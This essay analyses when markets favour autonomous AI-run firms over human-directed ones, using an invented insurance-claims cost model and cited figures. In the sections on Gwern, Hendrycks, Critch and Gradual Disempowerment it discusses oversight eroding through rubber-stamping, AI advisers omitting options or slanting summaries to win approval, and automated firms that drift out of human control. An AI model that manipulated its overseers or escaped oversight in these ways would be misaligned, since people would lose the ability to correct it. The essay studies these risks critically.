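# When Markets for AI Services Do and Do Not Favour Autonomous Firms

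## Human-directed services, autonomous firms and market selection

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) for work such as writing, planning, buying and answering customers, and they differ in how much of it AI systems may do without human approval. In some firms, a person requests each piece of work and checks the result before it has important consequences. In others, AI systems decide and act with little or no human supervision. Both kinds of firm can sell the same product to the same customers, and competition between them may favour one way of organising the work over the other.

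A *bounded AI service* is AI work that someone requests, with a defined task, limited resources and an end point. Translating a contract is an example, since the work ends when the system delivers the translation. A *human-directed firm* is one in which people set the goals and approve or check its AI systems' consequential actions. An *autonomous firm* is one in which AI systems take most operating decisions without case-by-case human approval, though it may still have human shareholders, directors and customers.

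The idea of AI as a supply of bounded services comes from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the common assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals. He instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a widening range of systems that perform tasks for clients, including developing new services, until together they cover everything a general-purpose agent could do. Agents would be one product among others, and people would choose what to ask for. Drexler argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines.

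A bounded service can still plan and act. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, counted self-driving cars as services because they do something a person wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The client doesn't have to be human, since Drexler also uses "client" for a program that calls on another program. A firm could therefore consist entirely of bounded services that order work from one another, without human staff. Bounding each job does not guarantee that humans direct the firm.

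### One claims business, run four ways

Insurance claims are a convenient example because the work is familiar and insurers already automate parts of it. When a customer reports a loss, someone must check whether the policy covers it, look for signs of fraud, set an amount, and pay or refuse. Mistakes can lead the insurer to pay too much or to withhold money it owes the customer. A business handling claims can divide this work between people and AI in at least four ways.

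In the most cautious arrangement, AI drafts and a person decides. The system summarises the file and proposes a letter, and the adjuster (the employee who settles claims) reads both and makes her own decision. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026), an analysis of how organisations adopt AI, describes this kind of help with single tasks as the dominant use of AI today, but notes a drawback: "Faster drafting still waits on approvals." Claims managers seem content with that, judging by Davis's *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (2026).

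A business can go further and let AI decide while a person approves. The insurer Allianz introduced such a system in Australia in July 2025 for claims on food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents that process each claim. One plans the work, another protects data security, and four others check the policy, confirm that bad weather struck the area, look for fraud and set the amount. An audit agent then writes a summary for a claims professional, who makes the payment decision. The software finishes its work on a claim under 500 Australian dollars in less than five minutes. Settlement as a whole takes between a few hours and a day, down from several days. The step at which an action waits for a person to accept or reject it is called the *approval loop*.

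A business that requires human approval for doubtful claims but lets AI settle routine ones is using *supervision by exception*, in which people set limits in advance and step in only on flagged cases. Allianz runs part of its German pet insurance this way. Software reads the invoice, compares it with the policy and settles the claim, or passes the file to a human expert if the case is uncertain. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the pet claims were processed fully automatically in 2025.

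Approval differs very little from supervision by exception. In Allianz's earlier account of the Australian system, a person makes every payment decision, while in the later one the human check applies to possible rejections, which go to experienced handlers. A firm that moved from the first rule to the second would only have to change which files it sends to a person. A customer claiming for spoiled food would notice no difference, except perhaps faster payment.

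Finally, AI can run the business. Besides settling claims, it would set the payment limits, negotiate with repairers, choose which insurers to work for and decide what to do with the profits. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that OpenAI's fifth and last stage of AI development is systems that can function as entire organisations. Some vendors already use similar language. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) reports that CLARA Analytics has launched "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims. But the term "workforce" still implies an employer, and an insurer using such a product could decide whether it drafts, recommends or pays.

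The four arrangements differ in what happens when the staff are away for a day. If AI only drafts, the drafts pile up unread. If a person must approve decisions, the decisions are ready but the payments wait for approval. Under supervision by exception, routine payments go out and flagged files wait. If AI runs the business, work continues as usual.

Engineers have long used scales of this sort. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a later example. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer can only read the activity logs and press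 an emergency off-switch. The approver level includes both the claims handler who signs every payment and the one who sees only flagged files. A study of competition needs to separate these two, because signing every payment takes a person's time on every claim.

A real company will also sit at several points on the scale at once. It may pay small claims automatically, have a manager approve large ones and let its board choose its markets. Allianz settles nearly half of its German pet claims without human involvement, but on any reasonable reading it is still a human-directed firm, because people set the limits, handle the doubtful cases and run the rest of the company.

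### Capability, permission and goals

Arguments about autonomous firms often fail to distinguish between how capable a system is, how much it may do without asking for approval, and who sets its goals. These can vary independently.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision for the developer. A highly capable agent may therefore have less autonomy than a crude one. In the claims office, a one-line rule with hardly any capability can pay every claim under 50 dollars without approval, while a state-of-the-art model may be allowed only to draft letters.

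Other work ties autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares published scales, describes one by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as capability grows. The two views are more compatible than they seem. Capability limits how much autonomy a careful firm would grant. For example, such a firm would not let a system that misreads one policy in ten pay claims unsupervised. Below that limit, the firm chooses how much autonomy to grant, and its choice depends on costs, customers and the law. As systems improve, the limit rises, and the level of autonomy depends more on the firm's choice.

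A further restraint, the narrowness of specialised software, now looks weaker. A system built only to draft letters cannot run a department, but foundation models are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that the 2019 report neglected them, and Drexler accepted much of this criticism four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but found a single general technology translating, writing code and answering medical questions. He added that general agents might be "more directly accessible than previously thought" and that their development seemed likely. He still describes AI as an ecology of systems that institutions need to direct, as Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 441*. The model that drafts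 a claims business's letters can probably also approve them, so the move from drafting to supervision by exception may need new permissions and some testing, but no new technology.

An AI system's goals are separate from its skill and permissions. Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction that Mustafa Suleyman proposed for an AI agent, to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. An agent given this instruction would have very wide permission, but its goal would come from a person. In the claims business, the board might tell the system to settle claims accurately or to keep payouts low, and customers would fare differently under the two instructions even if the system's skill and permissions were identical. Drexler distinguishes services from agents by their goals rather than their knowledge, as Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022)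 stresses. On this view, software becomes more agent-like as its goals cover more domains and longer periods. Drexler allowed that an autonomous system at the far end of this range might serve no outside client, and the word "service" would then no longer fit.

A firm's written account of how humans direct its AI systems can differ from what happens. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's objective to a contract, which never covers every case, so the system may pursue something its owner did not intend. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, in which a user who has stopped paying attention approves whatever appears. They also define a "user" as any entity, human or AI, that issues a request, so the approver in a heavily automated company may be another program. A claims firm with one employee who clicks "approve" four hundred times an hour would have an approval loop on paper but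 belong near the autonomous end of the scale in practice.

### How market selection works

Market selection happens through ordinary commercial events. A firm with lower costs or a better product can charge less or keep more profit. Customers move to it, investors back it, and it grows. Rivals that lose business copy its methods, sell themselves to it or close. Suppliers turn those methods into a product, as CLARA has done with claims work, and offer it to everyone else. After some years most of the industry works that way, although nobody chose it for the industry as a whole. *Selection for autonomy* occurs when more autonomous firms gain market share because they earn more or survive more often, whether or not anyone intends it.

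The insurer Lemonade, which relies heavily on AI, suggests how such growth might begin. In an investor document, it reports that its cost per claim fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, and it credits AI for much of the improvement. Over thirteen quarters the company cut its workforce by 6% while adding 1.2 million customers, according to CTech's *Lemonade rallies on strong results, shows AI is paying off*. In 2025 its premiums in force grew by 31% to $1.24 billion, and its customers rose from 2.4 million to nearly 3 million (Insurance Journal, 2026). Lemonade still made a loss that year. Investors funded part of the growth in the hope of later profit, and the share price rose 70% in twelve months, so a practice can spread before it has proved profitable.

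These figures do not prove that autonomy is profitable. Pricing, advertising and demand for pet insurance could all have contributed, and an insurer can reduce the cost of handling claims by automating the checks while its staff still make every important decision.

Market selection also depends only on a firm's revenue and costs. If customers cannot tell careful claims handling from careless, the careless firm keeps the savings and loses no business. Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should. When buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from sound ones, the mutants spread in every stable equilibrium, until all economic activity is AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. The model is about machines rather than firms, and its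 result depends on buyers' inability to tell the machines apart perfectly, but it shows that voluntary trades can produce an outcome nobody wants.

### When a human-directed firm survives

Suppose two claims-handling businesses buy the same AI models and serve the same customers. In the human-directed business, people set the goals and approve consequential payments and refusals. The autonomous business has removed the approval step. Since the two are equally capable, whether the human-directed business keeps its customers and stays solvent depends on how much it costs to keep people in charge and how much their involvement earns.

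The main disadvantages of human direction are wages and delay. They matter more where competition is strong, because a business with loyal customers can absorb an expense that would bankrupt one competing on price alone. Delay matters more to a buyer comparing instant quotes, who may not wait even a minute, than to a claimant, who may wait a day for a decision.

A human reviewer may catch errors, but the firm gains only if those errors would have cost it something. Suppose a mishandled claim leaves a flooded house wet for an extra month, causing $1,000 of damage, and the claims firm bears $200 of that through liability, insurance and lost business. The *priced share of harm* (λ) is the fraction of the damage a firm causes that it pays for, which here is 0.2. A reviewer who prevents the mistake saves $1,000 in total but only $200 for the firm, so the firm may reasonably conclude that employing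 her costs more than it saves.

*Verification cost* is the cost of establishing that an AI system's work is correct and within its instructions. A high verification cost can help either business, because it raises expenses for the firm that checks but also makes it harder for the firm that does not check to persuade customers and insurers to trust it.

Law can change the comparison more directly. An *oversight rule* is a legal requirement that a person take part in, or be able to stop, a class of decisions. If a regulator enforces such a rule on both claims businesses, the autonomous one has to bring its people back. *Legal capacity*, the legally recognised power to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, affects how much of a business AI can run, since someone or something with that capacity has to hold the bank account. One candidate for this role is an *algorithm-controlled company*,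 a legal entity in which software makes the decisions in practice.

A human-directed business can survive to different degrees. It might hold the whole market, keep only the customers who will pay extra for a person, or retain human approval in name while the approvals become automatic. How long human review lasts also depends on why the business uses it. An insurer that keeps reviewers because the software still makes expensive mistakes has less reason to keep them once the software improves, whereas one that keeps them because the law requires it can afford to do so for as long as the law also binds its competitors.

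## The case that autonomy wins and the case that it need not

Writers who expect AI to become very capable disagree about how competition will then affect human-directed firms. Drexler argues that people can use excellent AI advice without giving up the important decisions, so a firm loses little by keeping them in charge. Others argue that every human decision takes time and money, so firms that eliminate these decisions will displace the rest. Both sides reason mostly from general principles rather than from data on firms.

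### Why people might keep the strategic decisions

Drexler's case depends on distinguishing tactical from strategic decisions. Tactical decisions are quick choices within an existing plan, such as steering a missile or placing a trade. He accepts that competition favours direct AI control for these decisions, because people are too slow. Strategic decisions set the plan. They usually have higher stakes, less urgency and less clear criteria, so he expects quality to matter more than speed. For an insurer, paying a $300 claim for spoiled food is tactical, while withdrawing from flood-prone towns is strategic.

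Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options, so a board can benefit from its intelligence while still making the choice. The system can discard any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none, and leave people to weigh the costs, benefits and risks of the rest. It need not rank them. Human choice need not be slow either, since a manager short of time can scan the options and make a "quick, gut choice".

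A strategy that people approve slowly can still include very fast actions. Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but provides for a swift counterstrike. Similarly, an insurer's board could decide in March that its software may triple the payment limit after any large storm, and the software could apply that rule within a second when a storm hits in July.

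Drexler concludes that senior decision makers will keep their authority, because handing over increasingly high-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits unless they are very confident that the AI's choices match their own preferences. But he allows an exception for those who are "forcibly dislodged", perhaps after losing the trust of more powerful people. This happens routinely in business, where shareholders replace managers whose firms earn less than their rivals. Executives' own preferences therefore matter little. They keep their authority only if this costs the owners little, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

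Drexler also argues that general-purpose agents offer buyers little extra value. Clients pay for services such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. His comprehensive AI services could therefore meet clients' needs without one agent that does everything. Separate components also let a buyer test each part, compare rival proposals and have one system look for faults in another's plan. Even so, he thinks someone will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

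This second argument supports human-directed firms less than it might appear to, because it concerns the design of the software, and a business made up of bounded services can still run without human staff. Drexler's more relevant claim is that human oversight of design work adds value because finding out what people want is part of the job. An architect's client, for example, wants to see the plans before the builders start. But someone claiming insurance for a freezer full of spoiled food mostly wants the money, so the insurer gains little by having an employee explore her preferences.

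### Why competition might remove them

The essayist Gwern argues the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives a person information to act on, as a navigation app does, while an agent AI acts by itself, as a self-driving car does. Gwern argues that buyers want results rather than advice, just as travellers would rather reach their destination than have good directions.

A person who stands between the advice and the action also limits speed. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some steps get faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the original time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). This factor never exceeds 1/*h*, however fast the software becomes, so a process in which a person takes half the original time can at most double in speed.

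As software gets faster, human review therefore accounts for a larger share of the delay. If a decision needs five minutes of computing and five minutes of review, removing the review makes it twice as fast. If the computing later takes only 30 seconds, removing the review makes it eleven times as fast. But the firm saves the same five minutes in both cases, and whether anyone will pay for that saving depends on the market, not on Amdahl's law. A securities trader might pay a great deal for those minutes, whereas a family waiting for a cheque to repair its kitchen would hardly notice them.

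Gwern adds that agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. In a toy problem Gwern cites, a system that picks its own examples needs on the order of log(1/ε) of them to reach an error rate of ε, while a system that takes examples as they come needs on the order of 1/ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten examples instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

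Software can have much of this freedom under human direction. An insurer can let its software choose which old claims to study while an adjuster still approves every payment. The autonomous firm has an advantage only where learning requires acting on real customers, for example by trying a thousand prices a day to see who buys. Even then, a manager could approve a range of prices and let the software experiment within it. Gwern also concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

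A firm that starts with careful checks may also abandon them gradually. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines companies whose staff at first check AI output closely. After months or years without a correction, the companies drop the checks to save effort. A company that used to write detailed instructions for its advertisements finds it can simply ask for a new campaign based on past successes. As the tasks become vaguer, companies give the AI systems the bank accounts and the power to hire and fire needed to carry them out.

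Each of these steps might look sensible to the manager who takes it, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A system that makes a ruinous mistake in one claim out of a thousand still has about a 37% chance of handling a thousand claims without making one. If the firm then dismisses its reviewer, it earns more than a rival that keeps its own, until the mistake happens. Which firm does better in the end depends on when the mistake happens and how much of the loss the firm that made it has to bear.

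Hendrycks places this story within a general theory of evolution. Natural selection needs variation, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some versions spread more than others). Companies meet all three conditions, since they use AI in different ways, keep and copy what works, and grow at different rates. These conditions establish that selection takes place, but not that it favours autonomous firms. If firms paid in full for their errors, the same process could spread careful checking. Hendrycks's claim that selection favours autonomy rests on a separate premise, that AI will be cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labour.

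According to an appendix, a sceptic who argues that selection is weak would need to show slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. A local water monopoly might meet those conditions, but online advertising does not. A sceptic could also accept that selection is strong but argue that it favours human direction in some markets, for instance where buyers refuse to deal with a firm that does not check its work.

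Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) extends the story to a whole economy. It begins with "management assistant" programs, much like Drexler's advisers, that study a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that they can let the software direct their staff, and companies that hold back begin to fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs no input from other companies. They abandon banks as too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, and humanity dies out.

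Critch then changes the details but keeps the same ending. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep pace, and governments demand regular reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon rejoins them. On this view, reforming a single company would achieve little, because the others would still be under pressure to produce.

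These stories assume that human-managed companies fall behind, without estimating by how much. They also combine two changes that could happen separately, since a company could run without human managers and still serve its shareholders faithfully. Selection for autonomy requires only the loss of human managers. Critch's companies stop serving their shareholders faithfully because their software's real objectives are opaque, shaped by whatever was productive during the early boom. Critch also mentions policy research on industries where competition raised safety standards, and suggests reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", though he says more work is needed to establish that level for a given industry.

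In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the economic incentives in more detail. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resources, which would put companies with strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage. They add that a firm can copy software for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and that governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace.

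Cheap copying and lighter taxes give firms a reason to employ fewer people, but not necessarily to give up human decisions. An insurer could replace 200 adjusters with software, keep five managers to set limits and approve large payments, and still save most of the wages. The case for removing those five depends on the claim that AI decides better and faster, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much keeping human decision-makers would disadvantage a firm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while it still made expensive mistakes, firms would have a lasting reason to employ reviewers, though there is little sign of this in recent progress.

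Human control could weaken even where autonomy offers no advantage yet, if firms invest less in their employees' skills. If insurers stop training adjusters because they expect software to take over, they may have nobody left in ten years who can judge the software's proposals. They would then be paying for human approval that catches very few mistakes.

### Whether strategy stays slow

Drexler expects few surprises that demand fast, large and unplanned changes of strategy. Critch's story suggests otherwise, since the automated companies in it negotiate and close deals faster than human-run firms can follow. Kulveit and colleagues similarly warn that financial markets may become too fast for people to take part in at all.

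Strategy can stay slow even when tactics are fast. Whether people can set it quickly enough depends on how long a plan remains useful compared with how long they need to revise it. A board that takes three weeks to choose a new plan can keep up if plans last two years, but not if they last two weeks. In many industries, plans last because of delays that faster thinking does little to shorten. An insurer that wants to enter another country needs a licence, capital and repairers. A competitor may use software to choose the country in a minute, but it must still wait for the same licence. A company that sells data to other companies' software has fewer such delays, and might change its product, prices and customers in an afternoon.

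Responses approved in advance help only with events that someone foresaw. The insurer's board planned for storms, but it may have no rule for a rival that signs exclusive contracts with every builder in the region overnight. The board could permit the software to "take whatever steps protect our market position", which would cover almost anything, but this would hand over the strategy while calling it a tactical rule. Such broad permissions become more tempting as rivals do new things more often.

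### Whether choosing from a menu is control

In "advanced chess", people and programs play as teams. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs proposed moves and people contributed a good deal by choosing among them, which is close to what Drexler recommends for strategy. But from about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now contribute little beyond preparing openings.

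Chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas the owners of a business may disagree about how much risk to accept or how to treat customers in a bad year. A better program cannot settle that disagreement by calculating further, so a person choosing from a menu of options can still express a preference even when she no longer improves the options. But her choice then brings the firm no extra profit unless customers or owners value it, so in a market that rewards only performance, involving her is an expense.

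The menu can also be misleading. Gwern repeats a warning by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that a system's summary may omit a drawback that matters to people, or present a proposal in the most attractive light. Drexler replies that developers need not train advisers to get their advice accepted, but he grants that competition may favour "perversely appealing messages". For example, a system asked to reduce claims costs might suggest three kinds of automation and leave out the option of hiring better adjusters.

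Hendrycks raises the harder problem that people who are formally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If only one of five options would keep the company solvent, the executive who approves it has little real choice. To have real control, she must be able to ask for other options, test the system's predictions and turn down the most profitable proposal. Better software can help with the first two, but whether she can refuse depends on how much profit the company can give up and still survive.

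### When every firm delegates its strategy

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, models an industry in which every firm already lets AI choose its business model. Each firm's AI system chooses from a catalogue that may contain billions or trillions of possible business models. In each period, the system picks one, the firm carries it out, and the system updates its beliefs based on the result. It observes results only for the business models it has tried. The paper generously assumes that each system has at least one theory that correctly predicts what it will observe.

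The industry settles into a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each firm's strategy is the best one according to its predictions, and those predictions are almost perfectly accurate about what happens. They may still be badly wrong about business models the firm has never tried. Suppose an insurer's system predicts that its current approach will earn $10 million a year and that employing its own builders would earn $6 million, when it would really earn $15 million. The insurer earns the predicted $10 million every year, so nothing prompts it to try employing builders.

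In this model, competition between machines need not destroy profits, because firms can settle into different profitable positions and have no reason to copy one another. New strategies also become rare long before the systems have used every strategy in their catalogues. Managers might therefore have plenty of time to deliberate after an initial period of rapid learning, as Drexler expects.

The paper then adds a manager who can introduce a business model from outside the catalogue. A retailer's software might, without help, combine low prices and high quality into a new offer. But it could not target particular groups of customers until managers discovered that buyers mean different things by "quality" and added this distinction to its data. Such an addition restarts the learning and can raise profits. If profits are already high enough, though, managers rationally leave the system alone.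 They keep the authority that Drexler expects them to keep but have no reason to use it, so their companies may behave much like autonomous ones.

The model includes no firm in which people always set the strategy, so it cannot show whether such a firm would lose to the others. It also assumes that people can sense when their picture of a business is incomplete and that current kinds of AI cannot. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* acknowledges that this is its most controversial assumption and that the difference may not last. As partial support, the paper cites AI's weak results on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that test reasoning about new problems, but AI scores on such puzzles have since risen sharply. Those gains may not carry over to business strategy, but if AI learns to sense when its own picture is incomplete, managers will lose their only contribution to profit in the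 model.

### How small delegations add up

A firm can lose control of its strategy without delegating a strategic decision. Suppose a pet insurer lets software set prices, place advertisements and decide how quickly to pay claims, all within limits that the board has approved. Pet owners in cities renew most often, so the software advertises to them, gives them better prices and pays them first. Two years later, most rural customers have left and the insurer has ended its contracts with rural vets, although nobody decided to leave the rural market.

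Navigation apps have a similar effect on roads. Gwern points out that an app only suggests a route to each driver, but so many drivers follow the suggestions that they change the traffic. Sometimes the route that looks best for each driver makes the journey slower for everyone.

Drexler stresses that strategies remain open to revision, so a board could notice the insurer's drift towards the cities and reverse it. The board would have to watch overall results as well as the limits on individual decisions, and act before reversal became too expensive. Hendrycks warns that people often lose the chance to correct AI systems once they depend on them. The insurer may also have lost the employees who understood rural customers. A limit on the combined result, such as a minimum share of rural business, would protect the board's strategy better than limits on individual decisions, though it would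 reduce profit somewhat.

### The conditions on which the dispute turns

Neither case holds in every market. Which of them holds in a particular one depends on these conditions:

- Cost gap: how much a firm saves by removing human decisions, beyond what it saves by automating the work. The cheap copying that Kulveit and colleagues describe mainly reduces the cost of the work.
- Strength of competition: how long a firm with higher costs can stay in business. Hendrycks and Critch both assume that it cannot do so for long.
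- Speed: how much business a firm loses while actions wait for approval, and how much of it the firm could recover with rules approved in advance.
- Checking: whether reviewers can find errors and missing options at a price the firm can afford, especially after their own skills have faded.
- Liability: whether a rare disaster costs the firm that caused it enough to outweigh years of savings on review.
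- Legal capacity: whether software can hold money and make contracts through a company without depending on people who could take back control.
- Regulation: whether an oversight rule binds every competitor, including those in countries that might relax their rules to attract business.

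## When removing the human lowers a firm's costs

The two claims businesses described earlier use the same AI models, but only one has an adjuster who approves every payment and refusal. Both pay the same for computing, so computing doesn't affect which firm has lower costs. The human-directed firm pays for the adjuster's time and loses money while claims wait for her. The autonomous firm makes more mistakes and bears part of their cost. It may also pay higher insurance premiums or legal bills because it has no reviewer.

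Per claim, autonomy is cheaper when

*v* + *D* > λ(*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ)*L* + *k*

The left side is what the firm saves by removing the reviewer, and the right side is what her absence costs it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | cost of human review per claim | $4 |
| *D* | cost of waiting for approval | $1 |
| *p*ₐ | rate of harmful errors without review | 1% |
| *p*ₕ | rate of harmful errors with review | 0.4% |
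| *L* | loss from each harmful error | $2,000 |
| *k* | extra premium or legal cost without review | $0.50 |
| λ | priced share of harm | varies |

These values are invented to illustrate how the parts of the condition interact. In practice, *v* depends on how hard the work is to check, *D* on how long customers will wait, and λ largely on liability law and insurance.

Without review, a thousand claims produce ten harmful errors instead of four. The six additional errors do $12,000 of damage, or $12 per claim. Removing the reviewer saves the firm $5 per claim and costs it $0.50, for a net saving of $4.50 before it pays for any damage. The two firms' costs are equal when firms pay for 4.50/12, or 37.5%, of the harm they cause. Above that share, the human-directed firm is cheaper. If firms pay for 60% of the harm, the human-directed firm spends $9.80 per claim on review, waiting and errors,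 and the autonomous firm spends $12.50. If they pay for 20%, the human-directed firm spends $6.60 and the autonomous firm spends $4.50.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how to measure the time that AI saves, makes the same comparison by calculating the cost per mistake at which a faster but less careful way of working stops being worthwhile. In the claims example that cost is $750, which is the $4.50 saved per claim divided by the 0.006 additional errors per claim. A manager who is unfamiliar with λ may still know whether a mishandled claim usually costs her firm more or less than $750.

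### How the example compares with real claims work

The median US adjuster earned $37.51 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, so $4 buys about six minutes of an adjuster's time, not counting the cost of benefits and office space. That may be enough to read a summary of a spoiled-food claim, but not to investigate a house fire.

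These error rates fit only easy claims. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six AI models on 3,780 constructed claim files for car, property and health insurance. Many files differ from another file in only a few facts, to test whether the decision changes when it should. The models were wrong about whether to pay in 20% to 26% of cases, while claims experts who worked through a sample were wrong in about 3%. Four of the six are lightweight models, and routine claims are probably easier than these, so error rates in practice may be lower. But at the error rates in this test, with $2,000 at stake in each error, using the best model instead of experts would add about $330 of harm per claim. Even if an expert took an hour to decide each claim, using one would pay for itself at a priced share of about 11%.

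A single insurer can therefore find autonomy cheaper for one kind of claim and far too expensive for another.

### When the software improves

If better software halves the unreviewed error rate to 0.5% and nothing else changes, a thousand claims produce five harmful errors without review and four with it. Review then prevents $2 of harm per claim but costs $5. The autonomous firm is cheaper even if it pays for all the harm it causes, because its additional errors and extra premium cost only $2.50 per claim. The law would have to charge firms 225% of the damage to make review worthwhile.

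Liability thus gives firms a reason to keep human reviewers only while the reviewers prevent enough harm to justify their cost. With the original software, raising the share of damage the firm pays for from 20% to 60% leads it to bring the reviewer back. With the improved software, even full liability does not. On these figures, bringing the reviewer back would be wasteful, because the firm would spend $5 to prevent $2 of damage. Keeping people in charge of the decisions for other reasons, such as accountability, would require something other than liability, for example an oversight rule.

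The calculation assumes that review still lets through 0.4% of claims with errors. But an adjuster who caught 60% of the old software's errors might also catch 60% of the new software's. The reviewed error rate would then fall to 0.2%, review would prevent $6 of harm per claim, and the break-even share would be 75%. Autonomy would cost the firm less at every priced share up to 100% only if the unreviewed error rate fell below 0.375%. However, if better software eliminates the obvious errors first, those that remain may be the ones that the adjuster also misses.

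Reviewers can also adjust how long they check. In Lijo's model, a worker searches a draft for an error, and the chance of finding it rises with time but with diminishing returns. The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the AI's error rate, while the rate of errors that slip through stays the same until the AI is good enough to need no checking. If review in the claims example followed this pattern, errors after review would stay at 0.4%, but the cost of review would fall from $4 to about $1, and the break-even share would be about 74%. A firm that shortens its reviews as the software improves therefore has a reason to keep its reviewers for longer than a firm that always spends six minutes per claim.

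Shorter reviews are dangerous if the firm underestimates the error rate. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers checking briefs that contained nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafting system's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but a manager in a similar position would see review costs fall immediately and learn about the errors later, if at all.

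A firm therefore needs to know *p*ₐ fairly precisely before dismissing its reviewer. Under full liability, the original fixed-price review costs more than it saves when *p*ₐ is below 0.625%. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, the firm could show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this threshold by auditing about 480 claims and finding no errors. Software with a true error rate of 0.5% would pass that test less than one time in ten, so the firm would usually have to audit many more claims.

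Human review can even increase errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that giving a group of cases to a person raises accuracy only if she is right more often than the software on those cases. If the software is right 99.5% of the time, an adjuster who decides each claim afresh must be right more often than that to improve accuracy. A tired or rushed adjuster may refuse claims that the software was right to pay. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends that firms count the correct outputs that reviewers needlessly change, along with the errors they catch and miss.

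### Reviewing only the riskiest claims

So far the choice has been between reviewing every claim and reviewing none. A third option is supervision by exception, in which a screening program estimates the risk of error in each claim and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose that, with the original software, the program picks out the riskiest 20% of claims, and these contain 80% of the errors that a reviewer could prevent.

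Reviewing a fifth of the claims at $5 each, including the cost of waiting, averages $1 per claim across all claims. The screen misses a fifth of the preventable harm, or $2.40 per claim. If the firm pays for all of that missed harm, the total is about $3.40 per claim before any extra premium, against $5 for full review and $12.50 for no review. These totals exclude the harm from errors that a reviewer would also miss, which is the same in all three cases.

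The saving is large because review prevents an average of $48 of harm on a flagged claim but only $3 on an unflagged one, and it costs $5 on either. The table shows the cost per claim under different conditions, assuming that a firm using the screen pays the whole $0.50 for *k*.

| Error rate without review | Priced share of harm | Review of every claim | Review of riskiest 20% | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
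| 1% | 100% | $5.00 | $3.90 | $12.50 |
| 1% | 20% | $5.00 | $1.98 | $2.90 |
| 0.5% | 100% | $5.00 | $1.90 | $2.50 |
| 0.5% | 20% | $5.00 | $1.58 | $0.90 |

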